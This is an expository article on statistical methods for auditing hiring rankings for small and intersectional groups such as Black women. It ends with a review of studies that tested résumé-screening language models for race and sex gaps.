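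They then gave the groups the score differences that earlier research had reported. When employers used a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview, about 75% of the simulated selections broke the four-fifths rule. These violations reflected real group differences in the simulation. But an auditor who sees only a ratio below 0.8 in a small pool cannot tell whether it came from a real group difference or from chance.

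Under the regulations, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if it is "based on small numbers" and is not statistically significant. Raghavan and Kim report that courts also do not always accept such a ratio as sufficient evidence, particularly in small samples.

A fixed threshold can also miss real differences in large groups. On census data, Ferrara and colleagues found a large group whose gap was within the 10-point tolerance but too consistent to be due to chance.

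### Leaving small groups out

The simplest response to noise is to ignore groups below a minimum size. New York City's rules for hiring audits, for example, let auditors exclude categories that make up less than 2% of the data. In the pool of 200, a minimum of 30 people would exclude Black women and reduce the average sampling variance by about a third. It would also prevent their unreliable selection rate from becoming the benchmark for other groups.

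But the audit would then leave out the group it was meant to check. In the selection that was proportional by race and by sex but included no Black women, white men would be the only remaining group with an impact ratio below 0.8.

Each attribute added to an audit makes the groups smaller, so a minimum group size excludes more people. In the census data that Lum and colleagues used, some combinations of race and sex have fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band have only one. Lum and colleagues warn that dropping such groups may further marginalise people who are already marginalised.

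A group may also be small because of the discrimination an audit is meant to detect. The General Motors plant in *DeGraffenreid* had employed one Black woman before 1970, and any minimum group size would have excluded her.

Merging small groups, or weighting disparities by group size as Kearns and colleagues do, is less drastic but can still hide a small group's exclusion.

An auditor can instead keep the row and print the counts, such as "0 of 20", without marking it pass or fail. A reader then knows that the employer interviewed no Black women, and that a blind ranking would have produced the same result about one time in nine.

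## How can an auditor tell a real gap from chance?

An auditor can calculate how often a blind ranking, in which the scores have nothing to do with race or sex, would produce a shortfall at least as large as the one observed. This probability is the p-value, and by convention a result is statistically significant when its p-value is below 5%. A low p-value is evidence that selection is related to group membership, but not that the employer discriminated, because the groups may differ in qualifications. A high p-value can mean that there is no gap, or that the group is too small for the test to detect one.

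### Exact tests

For a single cut-off, the hypergeometric distribution gives the p-value exactly. The auditor adds up the probabilities of the observed count and every lower count. In the first section's example, one of the 20 Black women in the pool of 200 got one of the 20 interviews:

p = P(0) + P(1) = 0.109 + 0.270 ≈ 0.38

If the employer had interviewed no Black women, the p-value would still be 11%, so no result at k = 20 could be a significant shortfall. Interviewing five or more Black women would be a significant surplus, with a probability of 3.5%. The employer would have to interview 27 people, none of them Black women, before the p-value fell below 5%. Group size and k are interchangeable in the formula, so at k = 20 a group needs at least 27 members for its complete exclusion to be significant.

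Repeated rounds make it easier to tell a real gap from chance. If the employer runs a second round with new applicants in the same proportions and again interviews no Black women, the chance of both results under a blind ranking is 0.109², or 1.2%.

The same test works for equal opportunity if the auditor includes only qualified people. In the first section's example, the employer selected 14 of the 20 qualified applicants, including one of the two qualified Black women. Even if it had selected neither woman, the p-value would be 6/20 × 5/19, or 7.9%.

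A second exact test isolates the combination of race and sex. Take the selection that was proportional by race and by sex but included no Black women. The auditor holds those totals fixed, at 8 women and 6 Black applicants among the 20, and counts the ways to reach them with x Black women:

ways = C(80, 6 + x) × C(60, 8 − x) × C(40, 6 − x) × C(20, x)

C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r people from n. Dividing each count by the total of the counts for all values of x gives the probabilities in the last column.

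| Black women in the top 20 | Any 20 people | Only selections with these totals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 27.0% | 26.1% |
| 2 | 30.0% | 40.8% |
| 3 | 19.9% | 23.1% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 4.9% |
| 5 or more | 3.5% | 0.4% |

With the totals fixed, a one-sided test gives a p-value of 4.8% for leaving out all the Black women, which is just significant at the 5% level. A two-sided test, which also counts surpluses at least as unlikely, gives 5.1%, so the result is no longer significant. An auditor should choose between the two tests before looking at the data.

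The tests in the two columns can give different results because they detect different things. If being a woman and being Black each multiply a person's odds of selection by some factor, those factors cancel out once the totals are fixed. The second test could therefore detect a penalty specific to Black women, but not separate penalties for sex and race.

### How many people does a test need?

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real gap of a given size. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each of two equally large groups needs about this many people:

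n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true selection rates. To detect a rate of 8% against 10%, the auditor needs 7.85 × 0.1636 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,200 people in each group. These rates have an impact ratio of 0.8, exactly the four-fifths threshold. The same ratio is much harder to detect when selection is stricter:

| True selection rates | People needed in each group |
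|---|---|
| 40% and 50% | 385 |
| 8% and 10% | 3,200 |
| 0.8% and 1% | 35,000 |

Larger gaps take less data to detect. Detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 10% takes about 430 people per group. A much larger comparison group also reduces the number needed from the small group, but by at most about half. If a tenth of applicants are Black women, detecting a difference between 8% and 10% still takes more than 1,600 Black women, in a pool of over 16,000 applicants.

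### Testing every cut-off

An auditor who doesn't know where recruiters stop reading may want to test every cut-off. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017) proposed a test for this in *FA\*IR*. The auditor sets a target share for one protected group, such as its share of the pool, and imagines filling each position by tossing a weighted coin that picks a group member with that probability. At each position, the ranking must have a minimum number of group members so far. That minimum is the smallest count for which the chance of the coin producing that many or fewer is above a chosen level, such as 10%.

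The examples come from XING, a job platform used mostly in German-speaking countries. A search for copywriters returned six men before the first woman. With a target share of 40%, the list fails at position 5 because the first five results must include at least one woman. A search for economists returned a woman first and then nine men, so it fails at position 9, where at least two women are required among the first nine results.

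Testing many positions raises the chance that a fair ranking fails somewhere. The checks overlap, since the top 10 contains the top 9, so standard corrections for independent tests would make real gaps too hard to detect. Zehlike and colleagues calculate the overall failure rate directly. They divide the list into blocks that end wherever the required minimum rises, then calculate the probability of each possible count after each block, dropping the cases that have already failed. They lower the significance level of each check until a fair ranking fails at most 10% of the time overall.

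The table applies this to the first 20 positions of a ranking of the 200 applicants. "Level" is the threshold for each check.

| Group and target share | Level | Minimum in top 5 | Top 10 | Top 15 | Top 20 | Fair rankings that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, 40% | 10% | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 18% |
| Women, 40% | 5% | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| Black applicants, 30% | 5% | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8% |
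| Black women, 10% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Without a correction, the checks for women would reject 18% of fair rankings. Using a significance level of 5% for each check lowers this to about 10%. Longer lists need a lower level. For a target share of 50%, Zehlike and colleagues calculate a level of 3.1% for 40 positions and 0.96% for 1,000.

The last row shows a problem for intersectional audits. With a target share of 10%, the minimum stays at zero until position 29, so a top 20 without any Black women passes every check. The test also treats each pick as an independent coin flip, but each pick from a real pool changes who is left. The hypergeometric distribution accounts for this, so it is more accurate for small pools.

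### Testing several groups together

The original FA\*IR covers only one protected group. *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, 2022) shows why repeating it for each group doesn't work for correcting a ranking. In its example, a lender ranks eight older white loan applicants first, then an older Black applicant, then a young white applicant. A target share of 30% for Black applicants and 30% for young applicants requires at least one of each in the top seven. Both corrections would fill position 7, and giving it to the young white applicant pushes the older Black applicant from ninth to tenth.

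Merging the two groups, with a target of 60%, fails in a different way because the lender can meet the combined minimum with three older Black applicants in the top seven while the first young white applicant ranks ninth.

The extension replaces the coin with a loaded die that has one side for each group, including intersectional groups. At each position, the auditor calculates the probability that the rolls so far would give every protected group at most its observed count. Several combinations of counts can pass at the same position, so the algorithm stores the permitted ones in a tree. It then corrects for repeated testing across the whole tree.

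In the selection with 8 white women, 6 Black men and no Black women, this joint probability is about 8% at position 20, if the target shares match the pool. A single check at the 10% level would flag the selection, but it would probably pass at the stricter level that repeated testing requires. Zehlike and colleagues also acknowledge that if a group has too few candidates to meet its minimums, any ranking will under-represent it.

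### Borrowing strength

An alternative to testing a small group on its own data is to combine those data with the pattern in larger groups. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. The auditor first predicts the rate for Black women from the effects of race and sex, using a regression without a term for their combination. The estimate is then a weighted average:

estimate = [n × observed rate + m × predicted rate] ÷ (n + m)

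Here n is the size of the group, and the prediction gets as much weight as data from m people. The prediction is a Bayesian prior, meaning what the auditor assumes before seeing the group's own data.

In the first section's example, women's representation ratio is 0.875 and Black applicants' ratio is 0.83. Multiplying the two ratios predicts a selection rate of 7.3% for Black women, but the observed rate is 5%. With m = 20, the estimate is 6.1%. If the prediction is held fixed, one more Black woman in the top 20 would raise the observed rate by 5 points but the estimate by only 2.5.

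The method works badly if something happens to Black women that doesn't happen to women or Black applicants in general. In the selection that was proportional by race and by sex, the method predicts a rate of 10% for Black women, although the employer interviewed none. The estimate is 5% with m = 20 and 8% with m = 80, and 8% is close to passing the four-fifths rule.

The next table compares the typical (root-mean-square) errors of the two approaches for a group of 20, with m = 20 and a prediction of 10% that is treated as certain.

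| True rate for Black women | Error of the observed rate | Error of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as predicted | 6.7 points | 3.4 points |
| 2%, far below the prediction | 3.1 points | 4.3 points |

Borrowing strength from other groups halves the error when the prediction is right, but when Black women face a disadvantage specific to them, it increases the error and always biases the estimate towards finding none.

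An auditor can estimate m from the data by measuring how far intersectional groups usually depart from the predictions. This can work well with many combinations of race, sex and age. With two races and two sexes, the totals leave only one count undetermined, so the auditor has only one departure to learn from and must mostly assume a value for m.

Some measures use a simpler prior that adds the same small number of imaginary people to every group. Němeček and colleagues warn that with many protected attributes, most groups have so few real members that the result depends mainly on the prior. An auditor who borrows strength should therefore also report the raw count and show how the estimate changes with m.

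### Size-adaptive tests

Ferrara and colleagues use different tests for large and small groups. Their 2025 method compares a group's selection rate with everyone else's. The auditor counts four kinds of people: selected and rejected, inside and outside the group. If each count is at least 30, a normal approximation gives an interval for the gap. If any count is lower, the auditor uses a Bayesian test instead:

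1. Add one imaginary person to each of the four counts, which is a weak prior known as "flat".
2. Draw many sets of selection rates that are plausible given these counts.
3. Calculate the gap for each set and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

In both cases, the method reports a violation only if the interval excludes zero. When none of the 20 interviews among the 200 applicants go to Black women, about 9% of the plausible gaps still favour Black women. The interval would exclude zero only if fewer than 2.5% did, so the method reports no violation.

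Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows why small groups need a separate test, with a classifier that uses US census records to predict who has a high income. The table gives 95% intervals, in percentage points, for the gap between each group and everyone else. The last column uses a prior based on the group's own records in the training data.

| Group | Members | Normal approximation | Flat prior | Prior from training data |
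|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "Other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 | −23.6 to 3.7 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 | −19.6 to 5.2 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 | −17.9 to −12.3 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 | −13.8 to −11.3 |

For the group of two, the normal approximation gives an interval barely one point wide. Bootstrapping gives the same interval, because both people have the same prediction and every resample repeats it. The flat prior gives a much wider interval that better reflects the uncertainty. The choice of prior has a large effect on the intervals for the smallest groups, but little effect for the largest.

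The threshold of 30 is a rule of thumb, but Ferrara found that changing it made little difference. Across all groups and 20 random splits of the census data, there were 1,159 violations with a threshold of 1, 1,098 with a threshold of 10 and 1,097 with a threshold of 30.

In the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, the fixed 10-point threshold described in the previous section flagged one small group in about half the random splits. The size-adaptive method found no violation in any of them. This consistency doesn't show that the method is accurate, because a test that can hardly ever detect a gap would also be consistent.

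Ferrara and colleagues identify when the test cannot detect a disadvantage. When 90% of people are rejected, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, for the test to detect one. A simple calculation gives nearly the same answer, since 35 people who each have a 90% chance of rejection would all be rejected 2.5% of the time. When only half of people are rejected, nine rejections in a group of ten are enough. Small groups are therefore hardest to audit when selection is strict. Intervals for equal opportunity are even wider because the metric counts only qualified people.

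### Measuring only the certain part of a gap

A test result of "violation" or "no violation" leaves out the size of the gap. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a measure called significant excess, which keeps some of that information. Significant excess is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval for the gap. If a group's selection rate is 10 points too low, with an interval from 6 to 14 points, the significant excess is 6 points. If the interval includes zero, the significant excess is zero. The paper takes its intervals from the size-adaptive method and averages the significant excess across groups.

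The average can mislead when an audit covers many tiny groups. Each tiny group usually contributes zero but still counts in the denominator, so adding groups too small to test tends to make a system look fairer.

To count violations, the paper applies a correction for testing many groups. It compares groups' sensitivities, as equal opportunity requires, and includes both single-attribute and intersectional groups:

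| Dataset | Groups tested | Average number of significant gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 221 | 61 |
| COMPAS | 35 | 27 |
| German credit | 31 | 0.3 |

The German data contain only 1,000 people, and only half of them are used for testing, so finding almost no significant gaps is weak evidence that the groups are treated equally.

Group size strongly affects whether an auditor can detect a real gap. In a simulation, the classifier found 85% of qualified people in a large reference group but only 70% in the disadvantaged groups. This difference was statistically significant in about 9% of cases when a disadvantaged group had about 5 qualified members, 52% when it had 30 and 95% when it had 120. Differences were also significant for 7% of groups with no real gap, so significant results were barely more common in the smallest disadvantaged groups than in groups with no gap.

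The paper also uses this idea to train fairer models with SAFER, a method that penalises mainly the gaps that the data support. In the simulation, a method that penalised every gap mostly learned to cancel noise. It reduced the average gap in the smallest disadvantaged groups by 9.0 points on the training data, but by only 3.7 points on new data. At a similar overall accuracy, SAFER reduced it by 9.8 points on the training data and 7.1 points on new data.

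*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges that this caution can leave a real gap in a small group uncertified, in which case SAFER withholds most of the correction that would reduce it. Lowering the standard of evidence protects small groups better but makes the model respond to more gaps that are only noise.

### Searching many subgroups

An auditor may not know in advance which groups to test. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups if every attribute is specified, and 59,048 if some can be left open, as in "Black women of any age." Search methods look for the worst-treated group without checking each one separately.

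Němeček and colleagues do this with mixed-integer optimization, a technique for problems where some choices are all-or-nothing, such as whether to include each attribute value in the group's description. The solver searches for the description with the largest size-weighted disparity and can guarantee that no other group has a larger one. In the worst case, its running time still grows exponentially.

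They also consider a measure that is easier to interpret, the difference between a group's share of the people selected and its share of the people rejected. They prove that the two measures always identify the same worst group, because:

difference in shares = weighted disparity ÷ (share selected × share rejected)

When the employer interviews no Black women, their weighted disparity is 0.01. Dividing by 0.1 × 0.9 gives 0.111, which matches the direct count, since Black women are 0% of those interviewed and 11.1% of those rejected. But in the selection that was proportional by race and by sex, all four intersectional groups have the same 11.1-point difference, so the solver could return any of them, including the two over-represented ones. A search restricted to shortfalls could still return either Black women or white men.

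Other methods start with broad groups and add one attribute at a time. They skip any group below a minimum size, along with its subgroups, which can't be larger, so they miss any gaps in those groups. An auditor can rank the remaining groups by their shortfall in the top k, or by their average score, as Pastor and Bonchi did with the law students.

#### Correcting for the search

The worst gap found in a search overstates the true gap, as the previous section explained, and its p-value is too low. If all 1,024 groups are treated equally, about 51 will have a p-value below 5% by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of groups searched. If 90% of people are rejected, a group whose members are all rejected needs at least 29 members to be significant in a one-sided test when it is tested alone, and at least 95 when the test is corrected for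 1,024 groups.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups flagged. The auditor sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the first with 5% ÷ (number of groups), the second with twice that, and so on. The auditor then flags every group up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. For example, if three of ten groups have p-values of 0.2%, 0.8% and 1.4% and the rest are above 10%, an auditor using Bonferroni compares each with 0.5% and flags one. With Benjamini–Hochberg, the auditor compares the three with 0.5%, 1% and 1.5% and flags all of them. The method's guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of dependence, but it may not cover groups that overlap or compete for a fixed number of places.

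Both corrections must count every group searched, not just those reported. An auditor with enough data can avoid most of the lost power by searching one year's applicants and testing the worst group on the next year's. An auditor who set out to test Black women doesn't need to correct for 1,023 other groups.

### Rankings that nobody can query

The tests so far compare head counts, so they cannot separate the effect of group membership from that of qualifications. Auditors can sometimes do this by changing the race or sex on an application and scoring it again, but a vendor may not give them access to the scoring system. Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, propose a method called Condor that needs only the finished ranking, each person's protected attributes and the features relevant to the task. It tests whether the ranking is still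 related to the protected attributes after accounting for those features:

1. Measure how similar each pair of people is in features, in protected attributes and in rank.
2. Remove from the similarities in rank and in protected attributes whatever the features can predict.
3. Measure how closely the remaining patterns match, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Generate 1,000 artificial sets of protected attributes that are related to the features but not otherwise to the ranking. The p-value is the share of these sets that match the ranking at least as closely as the real attributes do.

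Condor then adds an ordinary test of whether the protected attributes are related to the ranking. If neither test finds a relationship, the audit reports no influence. If only the ordinary test finds one, the influence is indirect and runs through the features. If both tests find one, the influence is direct.

The remaining combination, a relationship that appears only after accounting for features, can occur when opposing effects cancel out, although Ferrara and colleagues call it "causally impossible". In the version of Yang and colleagues' simulation where Black applicants lift more, that advantage could exactly offset the direct penalty. Race would then be unrelated to rank until the auditor accounted for lifting, and that relationship would be evidence of discrimination.

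Condor also assumes that the auditor has every relevant feature the ranker used. If the ranker used interview ratings that the auditor lacks, and the ratings differ by race, Condor could report a direct influence of race. But if the features themselves reflect discrimination, Condor classifies their effect as indirect.

Ferrara and colleagues tested Condor against three older methods. On simulated data for 1,000 people, Condor detected direct influence when there was some and generally found none when there was none. They also built rankings from the census and COMPAS data by mixing a score based on features with one based on protected attributes. When they replaced the protected attributes with random noise, Condor correctly found no influence, while two of the three older methods reported some.

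The method can also miss a real influence. In the COMPAS results, none of the methods detected any influence when protected attributes had less than half the weight in the score. Ferrara and colleagues call this correct because the influence was small, but the score was built so that any weight above zero was a direct influence.

Finally, they applied Condor to five real datasets, ranking people by a recorded outcome such as income or reoffending. Most protected attributes had no detectable influence, but race directly influenced income in the census data. These results test the method but aren't evidence about hiring, because the rankings didn't come from a hiring tool.

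Condor tests the whole ranking rather than just the top k, so a dependence between group and rank far below the cut-off can produce a positive result. It can test race and sex together, but a positive result does not identify which intersectional group is affected, and a small group has little effect on the overall score. Ferrara and colleagues leave guarantees for intersectional groups to future work.

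### "No gap detected" and "no gap"

A non-significant result does not show that the groups are treated equally. If one of 20 Black women is interviewed, the 95% interval for their true selection rate runs from 0.1% to 25%. Their true rate could be close to zero or more than twice the 11.25% observed for white men. Even if none of the 20 were interviewed, the data would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%.

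To show that there is no meaningful gap, an auditor has to reverse the usual test by first deciding how large a gap would be tolerable, then checking whether the data rule out anything larger. Suppose two groups both have a true selection rate of 10%, and the auditor wants to show that one is at most 2 points below the other. To have an 80% chance of showing this at the 5% level, the auditor needs about 2,800 people in each group, and few employers have that many Black women applying for one type of job.

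*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends calling a group "unresolved" if its gap is not significant, and reporting its raw gap, interval, head count and the smallest gap the test could have detected. The auditor can then collect more data or merge groups, though merging may hide the unresolved group.

If the group is still too small, the paper recommends looking at other evidence: how the decision procedure works, which features it uses, how a protected attribute could affect them, and what the organisation has done in practice. For the 20 Black women, an auditor might check whether the score deducts points for something irrelevant to the job that is more common among them, since this check doesn't depend on how many of them applied.

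## What have tests of résumé-ranking models found for Black women?

An auditor who can run a ranking model can test it without waiting for enough Black women to apply. The auditor gives the model the same résumés for every group, changing only the names, and compares how it ranks them. This makes every group large enough to study and keeps qualifications equal across groups. Economists have long used such résumés to test employers for discrimination, and researchers now use them to test language models.

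In a 2024 test, Black women did worse than white women more often than the reverse, but usually did better than Black men. In most tests of newer models, Black women did at least as well as white men. Several of the studies publish only separate totals for race and sex, which don't fully show how Black women fared.

### The 2024 retrieval test

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. All three (E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral) are versions of the open language model Mistral-7B. The test used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including accountants, engineers and schoolteachers.

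Wilson and Caliskan copied each résumé under 20 first names from each of four groups, always with the surname Williams. They ranked the copies by their similarity to each job description and selected the top 10%. They used three models and nine occupations, which gave 27 tests for each comparison of two groups. The table shows how often one group had a significantly higher selection rate than the other.

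| Comparison | First group ahead | Second group ahead | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| Men and women | 52% | 11% | 37% |
| White women and Black women | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| Black women and Black men | 67% | 15% | 19% |
| White men and white women | 19% | 26% | 56% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages count tests, so they don't measure how large the gaps were.

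Overall results for men and women are a poor guide to Black women's results. Men were ahead of women in about half the tests, but Black women were ahead of Black men in two thirds, and white women were ahead of white men slightly more often than behind. Each pair of groups had its own pool and therefore its own top 10%. If all the comparisons had used the same selection, this pattern would be hard to explain, because the rate for women is an average of the rates for white and Black women. In the pool with all four groups, résumés with white names usually took more than half the places, so Black women's lead over Black men may have done little to get them selected.

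Overall results for women can be misleading about Black women. GritLM was the only model that ever favoured women overall, but it placed white women ahead of Black women in all nine occupations.

The results also depended on how common the names were. The white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to reflect the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names, Black names were ahead in 52% of tests and white names in 22%. They ran this check only for race and sex separately, not for combinations of the two. Black women's and Black men's names were already about equally common, so the comparison between them is less open to doubt than the one between Black and white women.

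### What the totals determine

Wilson and Caliskan compared only pairs of groups that share a race or a sex, so they never compared Black women with white men. With equal numbers in each group, however, the race and sex totals determine that gap exactly:

Black women's rate − white men's rate = (women's rate − men's rate) + (Black rate − white rate)

White names were ahead in 23 of the 27 tests and men's names in 14, so both were ahead in at least ten. In those tests, Black women had a lower selection rate than white men. This follows from adding the race gap to the gender gap. White women and Black men cancel out because each group raises one gap and lowers the other, which leaves only the difference between white men and Black women.

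The formula also works for average scores. But the totals do not determine how Black women compare with white women or Black men, because those gaps depend on whether a Black name has the same effect for women as for men.

### Conflicting results for GPT-3.5

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. They assigned names at random and drew each applicant's education, experience and skills at random from realistic distributions. The table compares each group with white men. The last column shows the results if the employer accepts everyone who scores at least 80, about 35% of applicants.

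| Group | Average score | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

Black women scored 0.16 points higher than white women and 0.68 points higher than Black men. Black applicants as a whole scored 0.07 points lower than white applicants, but only because of the penalty for Black men.

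Gaps of less than a point on a 100-point scale can still affect acceptance rates, because many applicants can be close to a cut-off. With a cut-off of 80 points, Black men's acceptance rate is about 0.91 times Black women's, which passes the four-fifths rule. If the scores followed a normal curve, the same gap would give a ratio of 0.86 when the employer accepts the top 10% of Black women and 0.80 when it accepts the top 1%. But GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an employer with a fixed number of places would also have to choose among many tied applicants.

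An and colleagues published a version covering five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. They summarise it in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). All five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men.

Other tests of GPT-3.5 had different results. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024) used 320 first names in simulated hiring and salary decisions, and found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 favoured white women over all other groups, including Black women. Wilson and Caliskan cite a Bloomberg investigation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which Black women ranked first for software engineering jobs in 11% of tests. If every group ranked first equally often, each would do so in 12.5% of tests with eight groups, or 25% with four.

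Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each model a job posting and one applicant at a time, and asked for a yes-or-no decision on calling the applicant back. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the race the names suggested, and twice as many pairs that differed by sex. GPT-3.5 called back white applicants 2.1 percentage points more often than Black applicants, and men 1.9 points more often than women. Adding the gaps puts Black women about 4 points behind white men, whereas An and colleagues found them ahead.

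The difference in tasks may explain some of this. GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of applicants in Gao and colleagues' test, so the result mostly reflects who it rejected from the bottom of the pool. An and colleagues' 80-point cut-off accepts about a third of applicants.

### Newer models

The other 13 models that Gao and colleagues tested date from March 2024 to April 2026. None significantly favoured white applicants, and nine significantly favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Of the 12 that they also tested for sex bias, ten favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes an audit in which models likewise rated women and people of colour above white men with the same application materials.

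Claude 3 Haiku had the largest sex gap in Gao and colleagues' test. If its sex and race gaps simply add up, its callback rate would be about 6 percentage points higher for Black women than for white men. Because the model called back only a quarter of applicants, white men's impact ratio would then be about 0.78, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

Gao and colleagues created all four intersectional groups but report only totals by race and by sex. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap in either, but it could still have treated Black women better or worse than white women and Black men.

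#### Ten models, four groups

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, report enough detail to separate the groups. They tested a base version and a post-trained version of ten open models. Base models are trained to predict text, and developers train post-trained models further to follow instructions and behave as intended. Each prompt described a vacancy and two applicants, and the model chose one to interview. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, sex and age. They ran 121,600 prompts per model version across 76 occupations and put the varied applicant first half the time.

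The table shows gaps, in percentage points, in how often the model chose the varied applicant. The race and sex gaps cover all ages. The last three columns compare applicants aged 22 to 35 with white men of the same age, and their figures may be off by about a point because of rounding.

| Model | Black against white | Women against men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
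| Granite 4, base | −6 | 0 | +5 | −2 | −7 |
| Gemma 3, base | −7 | +1 | +4 | −5 | −6 |
| Granite 4, post-trained | +1 | +4 | +4 | +1 | +5 |
| Ernie 4.5, post-trained | 0 | 0 | +3 | +3 | +2 |
| Qwen 3.5, post-trained | +1 | +2 | 0 | +1 | +4 |

The base version of Granite 4 had no overall sex gap because two opposite gaps cancelled out. White women were 5 points ahead of white men, and Black women were 5 points behind Black men. The model would have passed an audit of sex alone, even though Black women were 12 points behind white women. In the post-trained Qwen 3.5, the small advantages for Black applicants and for women came mostly from Black women.

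For younger applicants, the effect of being both Black and female differed significantly from the sum of the separate effects in 11 of the 20 model versions. In all ten post-trained models, younger Black women were ahead of younger white men, by 2 to 11 points. They ranged from 1 point behind white women to 6 points ahead, and from 1 point behind Black men to 9 points ahead.

Older age could reverse the advantage. In the post-trained GLM 4, Black women aged 45 to 58 were about 15 points behind younger Black women and 9 points behind younger white men. A test that used only recent graduates would not have shown this reversal.

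Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training explain why newer models no longer favour white applicants. Bone and colleagues' results only partly support this. Post-training removed the large gaps against Black applicants in Gemma 3 and Granite 4, but the average change in the race gap in the other models was close to zero.

#### Realistic prompts

Adding detail to a prompt can create gaps that a simpler test would miss. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to discriminate, and found almost no bias with short, simple prompts. When they added details such as the company's name and a description of its culture, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in favour of Black applicants and women. The gap for one open model, Mistral Small, rose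 from 2 points to 11.

Asking commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the race gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%. None of the explanations that Karvonen and Marks checked mentioned race or sex. They tested race and sex separately, so their results suggest that Black women were ahead of white men but don't show how Black women compared with white women or Black men.

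### Equal averages, different decisions

A model can treat groups equally on average and still make decisions that depend on an applicant's name. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) studied hiring systems in which one model summarises a résumé and another scores the summary. The study used names for eight combinations of race and sex. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth assessing the applicant's fit for the job.

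When the scoring models were given only the fourth sentence of each model-written summary, average scores barely differed between the eight groups. But at a cut-off of 6 out of 10, two copies of the same résumé with names from different groups received opposite decisions 9% to 10% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% when the models scored the résumé itself. No group consistently gained or lost. So Black women could be selected at the same rate as everyone else while individual Black women were rejected because of how a model had worded their summaries.

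Much of this was instability rather than a response to race or sex. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name greatly altered the tone of the fourth sentence, running the model again with the same name also greatly altered it.

Other features of a test can have larger effects than the demographic gaps it is meant to measure. *Fragile preferences* reports that the order of the résumés generally mattered more than sex or name. Models also favoured particular names for no obvious reason: Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 64% of 128 comparisons. With only a few names per group, a researcher could mistake such a preference for racial bias. Bone and colleagues reduced this risk by using about 500 full names for each group. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a preregistered audit of hiring, lending and medical triage, found that ties and order effects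 were about as large as the demographic gaps, according to *Can AI Judge You?* (2026).

### Which group fares worst?

The studies differ in which group they find most disadvantaged and in how they measure selection. Only Wilson and Caliskan's main test selects a fixed share from the top of a ranked pool.

| Test | How the model judged applicants | Group that fared worst |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Ranked a pool; top 10% selected | Black men |
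| An and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Scored each applicant out of 100 | Black men |
| Bone and colleagues, base Granite 4 and Gemma 3 | Chose one of two | Black women |
| Bone and colleagues, ten post-trained models | Chose one of two | White men, sometimes tied |
| Gao and colleagues | Said yes or no to each applicant | Only totals reported |
| Karvonen and Marks | Said yes or no to each applicant | Only totals reported |
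| Nghiem and colleagues, fourth sentence only | Scored each applicant out of 10 | No consistent group |

The rows for Bone and colleagues refer to younger applicants. Choosing one of two applicants selects 50% of them, so those gaps could look quite different if an employer interviewed one in a hundred. Average scores can be an even weaker guide, since Cyberey and colleagues found that these scores barely predicted which groups' résumés a model would select.

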